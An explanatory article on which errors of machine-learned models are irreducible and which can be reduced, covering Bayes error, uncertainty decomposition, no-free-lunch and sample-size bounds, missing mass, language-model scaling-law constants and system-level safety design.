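# Irreducible and reducible limits of machine-learned models

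## What it means for a limit to be irreducible

A learned model is a function that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out as a program. It takes an input (a camera image, a patient's test results, the first half of a sentence) and returns an output (the label "pedestrian", a probability of disease, the next word). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, billions of them in a large neural network. Training changes these numbers until the outputs on a collection of examples come close to the recorded right answers. Learned models are now used in medical imaging, driver assistance and conversational software, and they all make mistakes. More examples or a better design would remove many of these mistakes. Mathematical proofs show that no method can remove certain others, but each proof holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to leave out when quoting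 the result.

In statistical learning theory, the examples used to train a model are called the training sample. Engineers set aside a second collection, the test sample, and count the model's errors on it after training. Because the model was not trained on these examples, its error rate on them can serve as an estimate of its error rate on new cases. This estimate depends on an assumption, usually that every example, whether in training, testing or later use, is drawn independently from a single fixed probability distribution over pairs of inputs and right answers. Independence means that one draw carries no information about the next. A single fixed distribution means that a situation that made up one case in a thousand during data collection will still make up one in a thousand next year.

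Real data are seldom independent samples from one fixed distribution. Successive frames of a video resemble each other, and a hospital that buys a new scanner starts to produce slightly different images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned models in cars, aircraft and medical devices, warns that statistical guarantees on a model's error rely on assumptions that don't hold in practice. A difference between the situations a model is trained on and those it is used in is called distribution shift. The extreme case is a novel input, which is of a kind absent from the training data.

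### Four parts of the error

Even when the assumption holds, a model's error has several sources. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate them by comparing four functions. Write R(f) for the expected error of a function f, averaged over the whole distribution; if every wrong answer counts 1 and every right answer 0, R(f) is simply the error rate. Let f\* be the best of all possible functions and f_F the best one in the family F that the designers chose, for instance all parameter settings of one network. Let f_n be the member of F that fits the n training examples best, and f_out the function that training in fact returned. Then

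R(f_out) = R(f\*) + [R(f_F) − R(f\*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_out) − R(f_n)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation is exact. Suppose the four functions have error rates of 3%, 5%, 9% and 10%. The first 3 points are the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible rule for the available inputs. If two patients have identical test results and only one of them is ill, any rule must treat them alike and will be wrong about one. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) describes this as the error even an omniscient agent would make.

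The next 2 points are approximation error: the family is too poor to contain the best rule. Another 4 points are estimation error, the price of having a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. Part of that price comes from situations that never turned up in the sample, and their total probability is the missing mass. The last point is optimisation error, because training stopped before it found the best fit. (In a particular case this term can be negative, since the function that fits the sample best need not do best on new cases.)

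Each remedy works on its own part. The table follows the one in Bottou and Bousquet, with a column for the Bayes error added.

| Change | Bayes error | Approximation error | Estimation error | Optimisation error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer model family | same | falls | rises | varies | rises |
| More training examples | same | same | falls | varies | rises |
| More exact training | same | same | same | falls | rises |

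A richer family therefore helps only while it reduces approximation error by more than it increases estimation error. When computing time is the main constraint, Bottou and Bousquet find that less precise training can give a better model, because it leaves time to process more examples. Estimation error can fall slowly as examples are added. In their simplest bound, for a family with d linear parameters trained on n examples, it is at most a constant times √(d/n), so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

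In the first row of the table, "richer" does not mean "with more parameters". *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews bounds that depend on the size of a network's weights instead of their number, and these stay useful when a network has more parameters than training examples. Two of the three approaches that the review compares leave out the last term by assuming an optimisation error of zero. The third covers all the terms, but only for a specially structured network with a specific training procedure.

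In practice the split is more useful for thinking about error than for measuring it, because a test measures only the sum, 10% in the example, and nobody observes f\* or f_F directly. Researchers can try to infer the floor from the shape of a curve. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) models the loss of a language model as a constant, plus a term that shrinks with the number of parameters, plus a term that shrinks with the amount of training text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for a different type of language model. The constant represents the Bayes error, but it is a fitted number and may be misleading. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) examined models that learn one task and then move to another, and fitted a curve with a non-zero "irreducible error". That constant also depended on how much data was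 available and how different the two tasks were, so it was a floor only for one training arrangement. A plateau in the error rate can also be mistaken for the floor. According to the National Academies, deep learning reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, from 26% to below 3%, so a plateau at 26% could never have been the Bayes error.

### Which conditions stay fixed

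An irreducible limit is an error or uncertainty that no method can remove while a stated set of conditions holds. A reducible limit is one that more data, a better method or a different system design can lower under the same conditions. Statisticians make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, as with the next throw of a fair die, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, as with a die that nobody has examined for bias. Textbooks tend to treat aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. However, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a change of setting can turn one into the other, and *Position* (2025) describes a dispute over how to classify uncertainty that comes from an overly limited model family.

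Any claimed floor depends on what its proof or measurement keeps constant, starting with the inputs, which define the Bayes error. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, gives the rule of thumb that adding more examples doesn't change the uncertainty from chance, but measuring more features of each example lowers it on average. For language models, *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the floor as a property of the language itself and of how much preceding text the model receives, with more text giving a lower floor.

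*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses this dependence as a formula. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output Y, measured in bits, and I(X;Y) the part of it that the input X resolves. The ratio I(X;Y)/H(Y) is a ceiling for models of any size, because processing an input cannot add information about the answer. The gap between this ceiling and 1 has two components. One is information that exists elsewhere, such as in a document, a clarification from the user or a further medical test, and a system that can fetch it raises the ceiling. The other arises where no determinate right answer exists, as in creative writing, and extra context does not help there. The inequality behind the ceiling is standard and hard to dispute, but the ratio counts bits of information, so a ceiling of 0.9 does not mean nine right answers out of ten.

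The source of the data matters as much as the inputs do, and the phrase "more data" leaves the source unspecified. Suppose a siren and a warning light in a factory always go on together, and the workers then leave the hall. A million records of this would not show whether the workers would leave for the siren alone, but one drill with the light switched off could. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the usual two-way division has no room for such cases, where the uncertainty is due to ignorance but no amount of data from normal operation reduces it.

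The floor also depends on the range of use. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of places, weather, speeds and tasks in which it is meant to work. A driving system for dry motorways in daylight faces a different distribution from one that must also work in snow at night, so it has a different floor. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without a stated range of use.

A model's limit also depends on which answers are allowed and which count as right. A model that must name a diagnosis for every X-ray will be wrong more often than one that may hand the unclear images to a radiologist. Declining to answer or act, and leaving the case to a fallback or a person, is called abstention. It can lower the error rate on the answered cases, but it doesn't change the Bayes error for a model that must answer every case. Abstention leaves work for the fallback or person, and it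 helps only if the model abstains on the cases it is likely to get wrong. Calibrated probabilities can help identify those cases. If a model is calibrated, about nine in ten of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 90% are true. The definition of a right answer matters because many different programs can meet the same specification. As Majumdar observes, nobody can therefore predict the exact text of a correct program from its specification, but a task that accepts any program that passes the tests may have no irreducible error.

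The discussion so far assumes that inputs arrive by chance. If an opponent chooses them, their usual frequencies no longer matter, and the outcome depends on the worst input the opponent can produce. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which changes to the pixels of a school-bus photograph, too small for a person to notice, led an image classifier to label it an ostrich. A low error rate on ordinary photographs is not evidence that a classifier can withstand such changes.

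### Existence, rate and worst case

Claims about failure also differ in strength. The weakest is that an error exists somewhere. A stronger claim gives the error rate, and a worst-case claim describes how bad the outcome is for the least favourable input. Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make an error. For example, a toy classifier might take a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and answer correctly except when the number lies between 0.5 and 0.500001. That interval contains infinitely many numbers, so no list of corrections to individual numbers could be complete. But the interval is only one millionth of the range, so the classifier errs on average once in a million uses. That is one error every two to three years if it makes a thousand decisions a day, and a thousand errors a day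 if it makes a billion.

The error rate does not describe the worst case. If the numbers are pressure readings and the narrow interval is where a valve must close, the one error in a million may be the only one that matters. An opponent who knows the interval can submit 0.5000005 every time and push the error rate to 100%. A certificate addresses the worst case. It is a mathematical proof that a given model keeps a stated property on a stated set of inputs, and it does not cover inputs outside that set.

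Impossibility theorems often belong to the weakest class. Some prove that language models must sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible false statements. Majumdar notes that these are existence proofs, which do not show how much failure to expect on a given task.

### The model and the system around it

A model's error rate, even when measured reliably, describes only one component of a system. For example, a vehicle's camera-based detector might miss 1% of obstacles, or 100 out of every 10,000. The vehicle also has a radar that can trigger an emergency brake on its own. If the radar stops the car in time for 95% of obstacles, and its failures are independent of the camera's, 5 of the 100 missed obstacles remain, or 0.05% of the total. If heavy rain impairs both sensors, the radar may catch only half of what the camera missed, and 50 remain. The detector's miss rate is 1% in both cases,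 but the vehicle's is ten times higher in the second because the radar catches fewer of the obstacles that the camera misses.

Safety engineers therefore attach their requirements to the system. The National Academies adopt a definition in which risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting, so a safe system can still make errors. For components, the committee compares a 5% error rate, which is excellent on ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards require of critical subsystems. It considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The size of that gap should not be taken literally, because one figure counts errors on single photographs and the other counts subsystem failures. This mismatch matters less for the National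 Academies' practical advice to designers, which is to expect that learned perception will never be perfect and to plan for that.

One such plan is a runtime monitor, a component that watches the model in operation and triggers a fallback when a condition is violated. The corresponding document is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes "acceptably safe" to mean a sufficiently low probability of failure over the operational domain, and assumes that some errors will remain. It also identifies the argument's weak point, which is that the failure rate in a safety case is estimated from samples and assumptions and may differ from the rate on the road. The difference between the two rates is the assurance gap.

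The surrounding system can also make a model's error more harmful than it had to be. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception software detected her but kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The model produced the wrong labels, but the design around it made braking wait for a stable label. A planner that slows for any object in the car's path, whatever its class, would not have needed the label.

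## Errors caused by noise and missing information

The Bayes error has a short formula when only two answers are possible. Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object is a pedestrian. Write x for the input and η(x) for the probability that an object with input x is a pedestrian. The answer "pedestrian" is then wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and the answer "not a pedestrian" is wrong with probability η(x). The best rule gives the more probable answer, so it errs with the smaller of the two probabilities:

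Bayes error = average over x of min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

The average weights each input by how often it occurs in use. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, credit the formula to a 1968 paper by Thomas Cover. The formula does not include the number of training examples. More examples help a model estimate η(x), but once its estimate for an input is exact, they cannot reduce its error on that input any further. If η(x) is 0.2, the model's best answer is still wrong one time in five.

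### A camera and a thermal sensor

Suppose a car's camera records some objects at night as pixel-for-pixel identical dark blurs. Out of 1,000 such blurs, 200 are pedestrians and 800 are bins, bushes and other objects. The most accurate camera-only rule is to label every blur "not a pedestrian", which gives a 20% error rate but misses every pedestrian. A larger network trained on a million more camera images would learn the same rule.

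Engineers now add a thermal sensor that reads hot for 95% of pedestrians and for 5% of other objects. Of the 1,000 blurs, 230 read hot (190 pedestrians and 40 other objects) and 770 read cold (10 pedestrians and 760 other objects). The best rule labels every hot blur a pedestrian and every cold blur another object, which makes 10 + 40 = 50 errors, or 5%. The 20% floor came from the camera's images, not from the learning. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* classifies limits of this kind, such as a sensor's resolution, field of view and noise, as uncertainty of observations, separate from uncertainty in the environment and in the technical system.

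An extra input cannot raise the Bayes error, because the best rule can ignore it. But it can make learning harder. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a plot in which a second feature separates two classes but also leaves more space where the model has no examples. Estimation error can therefore rise while the Bayes error falls. As with the camera and the radar in heavy rain, the 5% figure holds only if the thermal sensor keeps its hit rate on the objects that the camera cannot resolve.

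### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

An error rate gives equal weight to missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. If a miss is c times as harmful as a false alarm, braking whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/(1 + c) minimizes the expected harm. The table shows the result for the 1,000 blurs, in units of the harm from one false alarm.

| Rule | Missed pedestrians | False alarms | Error rate | Cost if c = 50 | Cost if c = 100 |
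|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 200 | 0 | 20% | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Brake if hot | 10 | 40 | 5% | 540 | 1,040 |
| Always brake | 0 | 800 | 80% | 800 | 800 |

With the camera alone, the car should brake for every blur at both cost ratios, even though this rule has an error rate of 80%. Adding the thermal sensor saves money at 50 to 1 but not at 100 to 1. At 100 to 1, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1%. A cold blur is still a pedestrian in 10 cases out of 770, or 1.3%, so the car should brake for every blur regardless of the sensor reading. The sensor stops saving money at 76 to 1. A sensor that cuts the Bayes error by three quarters can therefore be worthless to the system that uses it. If the sensor missed 1% of pedestrians instead of 5%, the cost at 100 to 1 would fall to 240.

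*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) turns this into a general principle. It starts from the decision and its losses, and measures uncertainty by the lowest expected loss given one's beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs but different losses therefore have good reason to measure uncertainty differently.

Plain error rates mislead most when one class is rare. If one object in a thousand is a pedestrian, the rule "never brake" has an error rate of 0.1%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) therefore also estimates the best achievable values of other measures, including the balanced error rate, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. "Never brake" has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the thermal rule has one of 5%. But the balanced error rate also fixes how much each kind of error counts. With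 200 pedestrians and 800 other objects, one miss counts as much as four false alarms, a ratio that comes from the class sizes rather than from how harmful each error is.

### Disagreement and mistakes in the labels

The people who label data make mistakes and disagree with one another, so a recorded label is not always the right answer. Suppose two classes are perfectly separable, but someone enters a random 5% of the labels wrongly. The Bayes error measured against the recorded labels is 5%, even though a model could classify every object correctly. A model with a true error rate of 1% would have a measured error rate of 5.9% (it disagrees with the label on 5% of the cases it gets right and on 95% of those it gets wrong). A measured error rate well below 5% would be suspicious, and Ushio and colleagues (2025) suggest using estimates of the Bayes error in this way to catch models that trained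 on the test set.

Correcting the test labels removes this floor. With enough examples, a model can overcome random mistakes in the training labels as long as fewer than half of the labels for each kind of input are wrong, because the most common label is then still the right one. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If labellers regularly record people in wheelchairs as "other object", the model learns to do the same, and a test labelled by the same people will score this as correct.

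Disagreement between labellers is harder to interpret than slips. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and for CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people labelled each of its 10,000 test images. Researchers used the share of votes for a class as η(x) in the formula to estimate the floor for the question "animal or not". The estimate was higher than the error rate of an existing Vision Transformer, which was wrong on 0.05% of the images. A true floor cannot be higher than an error rate that some model achieves. The limited number of voters does not explain the result, because Ushio and colleagues prove that it biases the estimate downwards.

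Their explanation is that the voters saw the photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from searches for the full-sized pictures. The votes therefore recorded how much people could make out in a thumbnail, and the model evidently extracted more information from the same pixels. Their proposed remedy keeps the votes' ranking of the images but rescales the probabilities to fit the original labels, and it gave far more reasonable estimates.

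Disagreement among labellers is a poor guide to the lowest achievable error when the right answer exists independently of them, but a better one when their judgement is the only standard. If 30% of readers find a comment offensive and 70% don't, no model can match a randomly chosen reader's verdict more than 70% of the time.

### The constant in the scaling laws of language models

Language models have a floor of a different kind. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in six would have a loss of ln 6, or about 1.79. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper behind the model Chinchilla, trained more than 400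 models and fitted their losses with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the constant that remains as both grow. The data term falls only slowly.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to replicate the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. The last column of the table shows each fit applied to a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

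| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 original | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.23 |
| 2024 re-estimate | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.16 |

The two values of E differ by 0.12, about four times the standard error of the new estimate. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which explains part of the difference. The correction raised the estimated floor and removed about a third of the improvement that seemed to remain for a model like Chinchilla.

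The form of the equation matters as well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, show that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors where a model is very large for its data or very small for it. The formula adds the effects of size and data separately, but in their measurements an increase in both at once usually lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They propose

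L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which is the old formula when k = 1. On their own set of training runs, this cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%. On a set from another group the gain at that range was slight, from 2.46% to 2.31%.

Both formulas include a constant E, the predicted loss at infinite model size and infinite data, where nobody has measured anything. An error of 5% on a loss of 2 is 0.1, nearly as much as the gap between the 2022 and 2024 estimates of E. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that if the original formula were exactly right, all training configurations would end up close to E with enough computing power, and the curve would no longer help anyone choose between them.

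Even a perfect estimate of E would describe only how unpredictable the next token is for one source of text and one tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Repetitive legal forms would have a lower E than private letters. A tokeniser with longer tokens tends to raise the loss per token on the same text, because each prediction covers more text.

E is also not a lower bound on the error rate in a task. Suppose that half of all writers answer a sum with "4" and the other half with "four". The best possible model gives each a probability of one half and has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on that token, yet both answers are correct. Conversely, one wrong digit in a drug dose hardly changes the average loss over thousands of tokens, but it can make the answer unsafe to use. Finding the lowest possible error rate for a task requires defining what counts as an error in that task and measuring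 those errors.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Engineers would like to know whether the uncertainty in a single prediction is aleatoric (from chance) or epistemic (from ignorance), because the remedies differ. More training data may reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty calls for a better sensor or a cautious fallback. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates from an X-ray that a patient has a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans with this score may all be truly ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell them apart. The score is calibrated in both cases.

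Some critics deny that the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty exists in the world. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that although a coin toss counts as chance, someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes that the boundary is a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise ties it to the chosen class of models. By contrast, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes aleatory uncertainty as variability that would persist under perfect knowledge, and considers the distinction central to choosing a method of risk assessment. The dark blurs support the critics' claim that the boundary is not in the world, since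 each object either is a pedestrian or is not, and the "chance" comes entirely from what the camera fails to record. The distinction is still useful in practice, because an engineer who fixes the inputs also fixes the boundary.

A more damaging objection is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, "aleatoric" has meant the spread in the training data, the spread in the test data, and an average computed from the model's own probabilities, which can all differ. The paper defines the irreducible part as the uncertainty that would remain after endless new data, given a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering the data. The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty may therefore change if any of these three changes. In the paper's experiments, the usual estimate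 of the reducible part was far off for small samples, even with toy models simple enough for exact calculation.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that the usual definition and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Uncertainty is epistemic by the definition if more training data would remove it, and by the measure if knowing some hidden fact would remove it. With the siren and the warning light that always go on together, the uncertainty is epistemic by the measure but not by the definition. The paper therefore adds a third class, for uncertainty that only a different source of data can reduce. If a small fraction p of the ordinary records reveal the hidden fact, more ordinary data can also reduce the uncertainty, but it takes on the order of 1/p records to make a difference.

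Current methods also separate the two kinds badly. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested nineteen of them on image benchmarks. Twelve of these produce a range of possible predictions for each image, which a standard formula splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic score. On ImageNet, the two scores ranked the images in nearly the same order for all twelve, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 (1 means identical order). Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

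That result is stronger evidence against the formulas than against the idea of separation. Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing two unrelated methods, one of them built to detect unfamiliar images. But the detector had been trained on the same kind and strength of image corruption that it had to recognise, and its lead over the other methods disappeared when the strength changed.

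The best defence of the distinction is a proof by Ahdritz and colleagues that the two kinds of error can be separated when each input has several independent labels. In the X-ray example, two doctors could judge each scan. They would disagree on about half of the scans if the scans were truly ambiguous, but would always agree if the scans were clear and only the model was uncertain. With one label per scan, the two situations produce identical data, so no method could distinguish them. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the data arise, but it holds on average over scans that receive the same prediction and may fail for an individual patient.

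It also requires labels to be drawn independently given the input, which is impossible for some tasks. Ahdritz and colleagues mention health outcomes, which happen only once per patient. The same problem is less obvious with the dark blurs. Two people who walk up to the object will always agree on what it is, so their labels would make the uncertainty look reducible, even though no model could resolve it from the camera image. An independent second label would have to come from a different object that produced the same blur.

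## What a finite sample cannot settle

Even when a task has clean labels, complete inputs and a Bayes error of zero, a model trained on it can fail because the training sample leaves too many answers undetermined. The number of mistakes a learner must expect depends on what its designers may assume about the task before seeing any data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner must label every point in a finite domain yes or no, and is trained on fewer than half as many labelled examples as there are points. For any such learner, there is a task that some function solves without error, but on which the learner's error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This form of the no-free-lunch theorem comes from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David.

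The proof starts with 2n points from the domain, where n is the number of training examples. There are 2^(2n) ways to label these points. Draw one labelling at random, then show the learner n examples drawn from the 2n points. At least half of the points remain unseen. At each unseen point, the labellings that agree with the sample are evenly split between yes and no, so any answer is wrong with probability 1/2. The average error is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling must produce an expected error of 1/4 or more. This labelling is the bad task. Let q be the probability that the error on this task is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the others, so 1/4 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8, which gives q ≥ 1/7.

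Real samples nearly always meet the condition on size. A questionnaire with 40 yes/no questions has about 1.1 trillion possible sets of answers, and no hospital will collect half of them. The premise that every labelling is equally possible is more questionable. Similar patients have similar diagnoses in only a tiny minority of labellings, so under this premise the sample carries no information about the unseen points. David Wolpert made the premise explicit in an older version of the theorem, published in 1996, which shows that every learner is right on 50% of unseen cases when averaged over all yes/no tasks.

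Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real tasks look nothing like a random draw from all labellings. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of bits. A random string has at most a 2^−99 chance of having a program at least 100 bits shorter than itself. They also prove that no model of limited size can predict random labels much better than guessing, even on the data it was fitted to. For example, if a model takes a million bits to describe, its loss on 100 million random yes/no labels can be only about 1% lower than the loss from guessing.

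Real labels are far more compressible than random ones. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to encode the labels of several data sets. Even with the bits for the network and the decoding software included, the total was well below the length of a plain list of the labels for most of the tabular data sets and for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This would be practically impossible if the labels were random. Data from different fields also seem to share structure. When the researchers rearranged tables about subjects such as airline delays into pictures, networks designed for photographs still learned from them.

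This refutes the premise for the tasks on which people have collected data so far, but learning still requires assumptions. Expecting the unseen part of a task to be as simple as the seen part is itself an inductive step, and Goldblum and colleagues begin their paper with Hume's problem of justifying such steps without circularity. A simple rule can also have rare exceptions. Take again the interval from 0.5 to 0.500001, and suppose all other numbers between 0 and 1 share one right answer. Writing down the interval's two ends takes about 40 bits, so the rule with the exception is almost as simple as the rule without it. A learner that prefers simple rules will pick the wrong one unless its sample includes a number from the interval, and a random sample of 100,000 numbers does so only about 10% of the time.

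### How error falls with the number of examples

If designers assume that the right rule belongs to a known family, they can calculate how much data they need to find it. The usual measure of a family's complexity is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have d = 3. They can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but no set of four points allows all sixteen. The no-free-lunch proof works unchanged on d points that a family can label in every way, so a learner with fewer than d/2 examples can fail badly even if the designers chose the right family.

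The same idea shows how the required sample grows as the target error ε shrinks. Let one of the d points be very common, and let the other d − 1 share a total probability of 5.4ε equally. After n examples, a fraction of about exp(−5.4εn/(d − 1)) of these rare points is still unseen, and the learner gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected error therefore stays above ε until n reaches about

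n = (d − 1)/(5.4ε).

For d = 1,001 and a target of 1%, this is about 18,400 examples, and for a target of 0.1% it is 184,000. These figures are for the hardest task in the family, and an easier one may need far fewer examples. Noisy labels raise the worst-case requirement to the order of d/ε², because detecting that one label is more common than another by a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² observations. Cutting the excess error tenfold then requires a hundred times as many examples.

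Bottou and Bousquet's √(d/n) bound is an upper bound on the estimation error. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) quote a similar bound on the gap between training error and true error, where d is the VC dimension. Apart from added logarithms, this second bound matches the noisy-label requirement. It is useful when the sample size n is much larger than d, but uninformative when d is larger than n.

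Mohsin and colleagues also claim a lower bound for learning arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern connects. They argue that to learn m such yes/no facts to within an error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model needs on the order of (m/ε²)·log(m/δ) examples. The factor 1/ε² cannot be right if the training data contain no errors and all facts turn up equally often. In that case, a learner that memorises what it sees would, with probability at least 1 − δ, know all m facts after m·ln(m/δ) examples and make no mistakes. For a million facts and δ = 1%, that is about 18 million examples. For ε = 1%, the claimed bound is 10,000 times higher, apart from an unstated constant. They are still right that a model can learn arbitrary facts only by seeing each of them.

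### Rare cases and the missing mass

Some kinds of cases are rarer than others, and a finite sample leaves out some of the rare ones. Engineers can estimate the total probability of the kinds they have missed, called the missing mass, without knowing what those kinds are. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. It works because removing a record leaves the sample with no others of its kind only if that kind occurred once. The fraction of such records therefore estimates how often a new record would be the first of its kind.

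Suppose engineers have sorted 1,000,000 recorded traffic scenes into kinds, and 2,000 of the kinds occur only once. The estimated chance that the next scene is of a new kind is 2,000/1,000,000 = 0.002, or one in 500. A car that encounters 1,000 scenes a day would meet about two such scenes.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the missing mass to bound the rate of false statements. It cites a proof that the estimate of the missing mass is accurate to within roughly 1/√n for any distribution. With a million scenes, that is 0.001, or half the estimate. The error is usually much smaller, because chance alone changes a count of 2,000 by only about 45, or 2%.

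Collecting more scenes reduces the missing mass, but often slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that under power-law distributions, the fraction of kinds that occur only once can stay constant as the data set grows. Suppose the number of kinds grows with the square root of the number of scenes, and half of the kinds always occur only once. The million scenes then contain 4,000 kinds, of which 2,000 occur once. A hundred million scenes would contain 40,000 kinds, of which 20,000 occur once, so the missing mass would fall only tenfold, from one in 500 to one in 5,000.

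The missing mass measures how often new kinds of scene occur, not how often the model errs or how much harm those scenes cause. A car that brakes for any object in its path may handle a new kind of scene well, and a model may fail on a kind it has seen several times. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide the scenes. It is 1 if the position of every leaf counts, because every scene is then of a new kind, and 0 if "road with traffic" is the only kind. A useful division separates scenes that call for different actions. Even with such a division, the estimate holds only if future scenes come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

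### The cost of slow power laws

For large language models, neither the VC dimension nor a count of kinds gives a usable forecast, so researchers extrapolate from measured losses. In the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is B/D^β. Halving this part takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. With β = 0.28, roughly the value in the original fit, that is about 12 times as much, so Chinchilla would need about 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Halving it again would take about 200 trillion.

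The table compares this exponent with others.

| Setting | What shrinks | Exponent | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known family, clean labels, worst case | error rate | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Known family, noisy labels, worst case | excess error | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Chinchilla, 2024 re-estimate | data part of the loss | 0.37 | 6.7 times | 540 times |
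| Chinchilla, 2022 original | data part of the loss | 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| OpenAI fit of 2020, no floor | whole loss | 0.095 | 1,500 times | 34 billion times |

Image recognition may also improve slowly with more data. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (Hammoudeh, Tedmori and Obeid, 2019) compares 76% accuracy after training on 1 million images with 79% after training on 300 million. But the two figures come from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

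Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, base a well-known pessimistic argument on the exponents in the bottom row of the table. These come from the OpenAI fit, in which the loss falls with an exponent of 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. They round these up to 0.1 and treat the loss as an error. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten billion times the resources, or 10^20 times with the compute exponent of 0.05. They conclude that making language models reliable enough for science is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

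Coveney and Succi concede that the loss is not really a measure of error, since a slightly wrong guess at the next word often has no consequences. A larger problem is that the 2020 formula has no constant term, so it treats the entire loss as removable. By the 2024 re-estimate, a model like Chinchilla has a loss of about 1.98, of which 1.82 is an irreducible floor. No amount of data could even halve this loss, let alone cut it tenfold. A model can be reliable without such a reduction, because much of the floor comes from writers' freedom to choose their words.

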